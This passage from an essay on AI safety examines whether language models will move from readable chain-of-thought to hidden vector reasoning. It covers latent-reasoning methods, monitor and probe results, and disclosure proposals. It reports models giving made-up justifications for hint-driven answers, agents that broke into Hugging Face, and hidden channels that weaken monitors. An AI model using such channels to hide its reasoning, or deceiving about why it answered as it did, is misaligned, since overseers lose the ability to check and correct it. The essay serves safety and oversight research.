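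draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same relationship and asks all leading companies to publish it for their own models. A correlation can't settle the question by itself, because developers often lower perplexity by training larger models, which tend to have more layers. However, OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain, so the explanations are compatible.

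On the public evidence, better pretraining probably explains much of Astra's improvement, and greater depth may explain some of the rest. OpenAI is well placed to run a clean test, which would compare two models with equal perplexity but different depths, then do the reverse with another pair.

### What the depth argument still supports

The depth argument is still good evidence against very long serial computations between written tokens. A system with a depth of 34,000 steps, twice the highest Redwood found in an open-weight model, would still have less than 1/200 the depth of the example with 1,000 latent steps. A model that writes its reasoning as text cannot secretly work through a plan with millions of dependent steps.

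This also answers part of another reader's worry about Astra. If a model can do the equivalent of 15 minutes of thinking without writing, perhaps it can do so again at every token and build up hours of unwritten thought. A transformer without latent reasoning can do a great deal of separate thinking this way, but it can't start each stretch from the conclusion of the last, because results from the late layers can return to the early layers only through the text.

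The argument is much less useful for judging whether a particular dangerous task needs a written chain of reasoning. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to need one as models learned to do more internally, and Astra's results suggest that this can happen quickly. OpenAI and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) both report that monitoring has become weaker, although OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

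A developer who wants to rely on the chain of thought for some task should therefore check that each new model fails at the task when it can't write out its reasoning. Ward and colleagues recommend that companies track time horizons without written reasoning, which their tests can estimate cheaply. Those estimates are lower limits, since a better prompt or a row of counting numbers may reveal more ability. A company can also calculate Redwood's depth measure before training a model, while it can still choose another design.

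For the dependence rule, this means that capability depends on written reasoning in long serial tasks, but less and less in short ones. Long serial tasks require a working memory that can carry results from a model's late layers back to its early ones. Today's models use text for this, but a vector could do the same job, and the theorems give no reason to prefer a memory that people can read.

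## Whether developers will keep reasoning readable

If vectors can replace text as a model's working memory, how long reasoning stays readable depends on how well vectors come to work, and on whether companies would choose not to use them if they worked well.

### Feeding the internal state back

An ordinary language model turns its last-layer vector into a token, then takes that token as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips the token and uses the vector directly as the next input. One special marker switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to generating tokens.

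A pretrained model has never received such inputs, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. They first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. For mathematics, they then replaced the first step of each solution with two vectors, then the first two steps with four, until six vectors replaced the whole solution. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors could hold whatever helped with later steps and didn't have to encode the sentences they replaced.

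| Training method | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the puzzles, filler tokens that carry no intermediate results did almost as well as latent reasoning, so most of the gain apparently came from the gradual training. In mathematics the vectors did matter. Removing reasoning lowered the score by 26.4 points, and Coconut recovered 17.6 of them, so $R$, the share of lost capability that a substitute recovers, was roughly 0.67.

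Later methods have come closer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested one called CODI, which trains a model to match the internal state it reaches just before answering when it reasons in writing. On the same kind of mathematics, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 25.5% with no reasoning, 55.5% with CODI and 61.9% with written reasoning, which makes $R$ about 0.82. A developer who wants the best possible scores would still choose written reasoning, though CODI needs far fewer steps per answer.

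Coconut is also awkward to train. Each vector depends on the one before, so training with six vectors takes six sequential passes through the model, plus a seventh to score the text.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way around much of this problem. Their model still writes a token at every step, but its next input combines that token with the last-layer vector:

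$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1})\odot\sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the last-layer vector from the previous position, $e_t$ is the vector of the token just written, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much to scale down each entry of the internal state. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed for each token.

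For training, they replaced the long sequence of dependent steps with a few passes over the whole text, each of which handles all positions at once. The first pass is ordinary. The second gives each position the vector that the position to its left produced in the first pass, and the third does the same with vectors from the second. Because every extra pass takes as much compute as the first, they trained normally for three-quarters of the run and added passes only at the end. When they used at most two passes, the model became unstable once it fed its state back for more steps than it had in training. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this.

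The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, the best new model scored 73.1% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion tokens. On programming problems, the scores were 48.8%, 44.9% and 50.0%, in the same order. Because of its extra passes, training the new model took as much computation as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. An ordinary model trained on that much text would probably still have done worse in mathematics, but either model might have done better at programming.

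The full-bandwidth transformer has other unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning often requires a developer to recalculate how likely a model is to write an answer that an earlier version of it produced. With this design, that means reconstructing the hidden states one position at a time, and Wang and colleagues have only untested ideas for doing so with little compute during training. The design also doesn't yet work with drafting several tokens at once, which many leading open-weight models do to save time.

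Still, this is a more plausible route away from readable reasoning than Coconut, because a developer who adds a hidden channel and keeps the text avoids the loss $(1-R)L$. The benefits only have to exceed the switching cost. The text would remain, but the model would need it less. Before fine-tuning, the full-bandwidth model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the hidden channel. The difference was smaller after fine-tuning, perhaps because the example solutions came from ordinary models that had to write everything out. The researchers acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor. A follow-up, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), widens the channel by also feeding back the outputs of individual parts of each layer.

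### Reasons to expect a change

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay, collects the main arguments on both sides. The best-known argument for moving from words to vectors is about bandwidth. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The last-layer vector in Wang and colleagues' model has 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 24,576 bits, or about 1,500 times as much. People developed words for talking to each other, so words are probably not the best medium for a machine that could pass on the whole vector.

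But this ratio exaggerates how much information a model loses by writing, since attention also gives later positions access to the internal states of earlier ones, though only from lower layers. Much of the vector may also be useless for the next step. Writing might even help, because having to choose from a fixed set of symbols can help a model recover more reliably from small errors.

The essay's second argument is that companies will lose less by using a fully recurrent model if they come to spend most of their computation on reinforcement learning, whose share is already growing. Such a model gives up parallel pretraining, but this matters less in reinforcement learning, where any model has to generate its answers one token at a time.

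### Reasons to expect text to last

Developers have more data for training models to reason in text than in vectors. Human writing and the synthetic text that models produce both spell out reasoning in words, and no comparable collection of useful vectors exists. A model also has to write emails, reports and code in the end. If its internal concepts are far from language, translating them takes extra work, and if they are close to language, the model gains less from avoiding words. Retraining a model that already reasons well in English might cost more than it saves.

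Recurrence also slows training, because a deeper computation takes longer for each piece of training data, however many chips a company owns. Training runs rarely last more than six months, so a company that spends more of that time on depth can't process as much data.

Readable reasoning is also useful to developers. Engineers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and safety teams use it to catch misuse. One reader of the essay added that a model could review its own written reasoning, insert a correction where it went wrong, and train on the improved version. Another reader, commenting on a related essay, *Reflections on Neuralese*, said that this usefulness gives even people who care only about capability a reason to keep reasoning readable.

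Full-bandwidth transformers weaken several of these arguments. They learn from ordinary text, most of their training remains parallel, and they can start from a partly trained ordinary model. They still produce a trace that engineers and customers can read. Developers may therefore keep a visible trace for its commercial value, even if it leaves out the reasoning that matters.

The essay's remaining argument, that nobody had made such a model work at scale, was still largely true in late 2026. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the full-bandwidth transformer has 1 billion. Davies and Bearman wrote in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) that no frontier model had been confirmed to use latent reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design would add depth within each token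 without carrying a hidden state from one token to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma, with 25.2 billion parameters, is a partial exception because it passes vectors between its revisions of a block of text.

The absence of such designs from frontier models is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, though. Recurrent networks had a record of failure going back decades, but the scheduling method that made the full-bandwidth transformer practical was only a few months old, so a company that wanted to try it at a larger size would hardly have had time to release the result.

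### Forecasting the change

Forecasting the end of text-based reasoning requires a definition of such reasoning. Under the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's definition, a system reasons in text if it meets two conditions. It must use at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, and any path of more than 100,000 "heavy" operations, such as matrix multiplications, must pass through discrete symbols that people can understand. The symbols don't have to be an accurate account of the reasoning.

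The essay tightens the limit to 10,000 operations, because a large transformer performs only about 500 in one pass. At the essay's five operations per layer, Coconut's six vectors in GPT-2 stay far below both limits. A full-bandwidth transformer with 24 layers performs about 120 operations per token, so within a single long answer its hidden path would exceed 10,000 operations (after about 83 tokens) and then 100,000 (after about 830).

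Roger's market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, stood at 47% when the essay appeared. The essay's author thought text was slightly more likely than that, but was still undecided. The market estimate predates both Astra and the full-bandwidth transformer. It is also about the first AI systems with transformative effects, whenever they arrive, so it isn't a probability for a particular year.

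*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company giving its model a high-bandwidth hidden memory in March 2027. As of December 2026, the public research is consistent with that date, but a working model with 1 billion parameters is far from a frontier product, and three months is very little time to develop one into the other.

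### Can people read the hidden states?

Losing the text would matter less if monitors could read the vectors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI has named monitoring internal activity as a possible supplement to reading chains of thought.

The most encouraging evidence comes from DiffusionGemma. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) first calculated its opaque serial depth in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, assuming that nobody could read what passes between revisions. With 48 revisions, the upper limit was 608,016 steps, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it came from. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the typical figure is about a third of the upper limit.

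Each vector that DiffusionGemma passes on is a blend of token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The researchers removed tokens with a probability of 3% or less from the blend, and the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. On 800 ordinary user requests, even after the first revision, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched the final word at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. If we count these tokens as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

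Monitors also did about equally well on the two models' final text. However, DiffusionGemma wrote most test answers in several blocks, one after another, so much of its reasoning had to pass through ordinary text. The final text can also leave out a necessary step. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

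Engels and colleagues warn against applying their result to other designs. DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to words because of how Google built it, and heavy reinforcement learning might change that. Another reason for caution is that cutting the vectors down to a few tokens did no harm, which means the model was getting little from the extra bandwidth. A design that gained a lot from its hidden channel would presumably carry information in it that a few tokens can't express. *Reflections on Neuralese* similarly argues that, in Coconut, translating a vector into its most likely tokens discards exactly the information that made the vector better than a token.

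Ferreira and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning. They trained small models to rely on hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020, and tested whether monitors could detect when the hint had changed the answer. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher rating to a random case where the model relied on the hint than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

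In mathematics, written reasoning helped because it often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. When it had, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, a model could usually make up a plausible reason for the hinted answer, and reading its reasoning added little. A probe on the model's activity while it wrote the answer was the best monitor in most cases, whether the reasoning was written or latent.

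| Model | Probe's score on new mathematics problems | Probe's score on new common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

SIM-CoT is a variant that trains each vector so that a second network can translate it back into a written step, which should make the reasoning easier to monitor. On common-sense questions, however, the translations collapsed into an uninformative pattern that began with "People". The probe then did barely better than chance on new questions of a similar kind.

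The study concludes that the task and the monitor's access to the model mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. That is a fair reading, but the experiments cover only models with 1 billion parameters and one simple behavior. Detecting that a model copied an answer is much easier than tracing a plan to deceive someone. Training a probe also requires labeled examples, which developers may not have for the kinds of misconduct they most want to catch, while someone reading written reasoning can notice something that nobody had thought to look for.

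### Keeping a feature on purpose

So far, developers in this account have weighed only capability and cost. They may also value readable reasoning for its own sake, which adds a term to the inequality for replacing a feature:

$$B > (1-R)L + C + M.$$

$M$ is what a company would lose by making its model harder to monitor, including weaker safety arguments, damage to its reputation and any legal penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden channel brings benefits of $B = 2$, loses no capability and costs 1 to introduce. A company that puts $M$ at zero adopts it, while one that puts $M$ at 3 doesn't. But if the first company then takes customers from the second, $B$ might rise to 5 for the second company, and it would adopt the channel too. Keeping reasoning readable therefore requires either that $M$ be large for nearly every company or that companies have some assurance that their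 rivals won't adopt hidden channels.

OpenAI evidently values monitorability. It has called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, and it said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if the system had been running. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper recommended that companies consider how their development decisions affect monitorability.

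OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 despite finding a substantial decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but does not say how large a decline would lead the company to withhold a model. It justifies the release partly by Astra's better behavior. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor. If the monitors that raised those flags read the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to Astra's reasoning becoming harder to read.

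The industry's advice has a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of leading AI companies, recommends architectures that must write out their reasoning to solve long serial problems, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals. But the recommendation applies "all else equal", so it doesn't cover cases where a hidden reasoning channel offers some advantage, and those are the only cases in which a company would consider one.

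Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to Fortune (2026). His worry is realistic because Wang and colleagues have published their code, and anyone with enough computing power can try it.

Two proposals would at least let outsiders see what companies are doing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. An outside evaluator could check the figures without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability,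 and let outside experts run their own tests.

If companies reported depth, their reports would reveal a switch to a full-bandwidth transformer, because that model's hidden state runs through the whole answer even though it still writes text. Depth reports could miss agents that share internal states, so Redwood Research asks companies to disclose such sharing separately.

Davies and Bearman propose a broader set of disclosures. They scored 21 possible indicators for how informative and practical they were, and chose five:

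- access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and to relevant details of the architecture
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- tests of whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer
- the share of harmful behavior that escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported something on all five indicators, though no single company had covered them all. The companies also used different tests, so nobody can reliably compare their results. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural details with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

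Disclosure could raise $M$ by making a decline embarrassing and by giving each company some evidence that its rivals are holding back. The Astra case suggests that embarrassment has limited force. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the reported change in architecture, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's account of the decline drew further scrutiny, but the company still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

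Neither proposal would forbid anything, so their effect depends on what customers, governments and rival companies do with the information. Davies and Bearman also consider only American developers. An agreement to keep reasoning readable would probably hold best while hidden channels offer small gains, because each company would then give up little by keeping its word. It therefore matters that Redwood Research insists on covering internal prototypes. A company can abandon a design fairly easily while it is still an experiment, but by the time a much better model is ready for release, the company has already done most of the work of switching.
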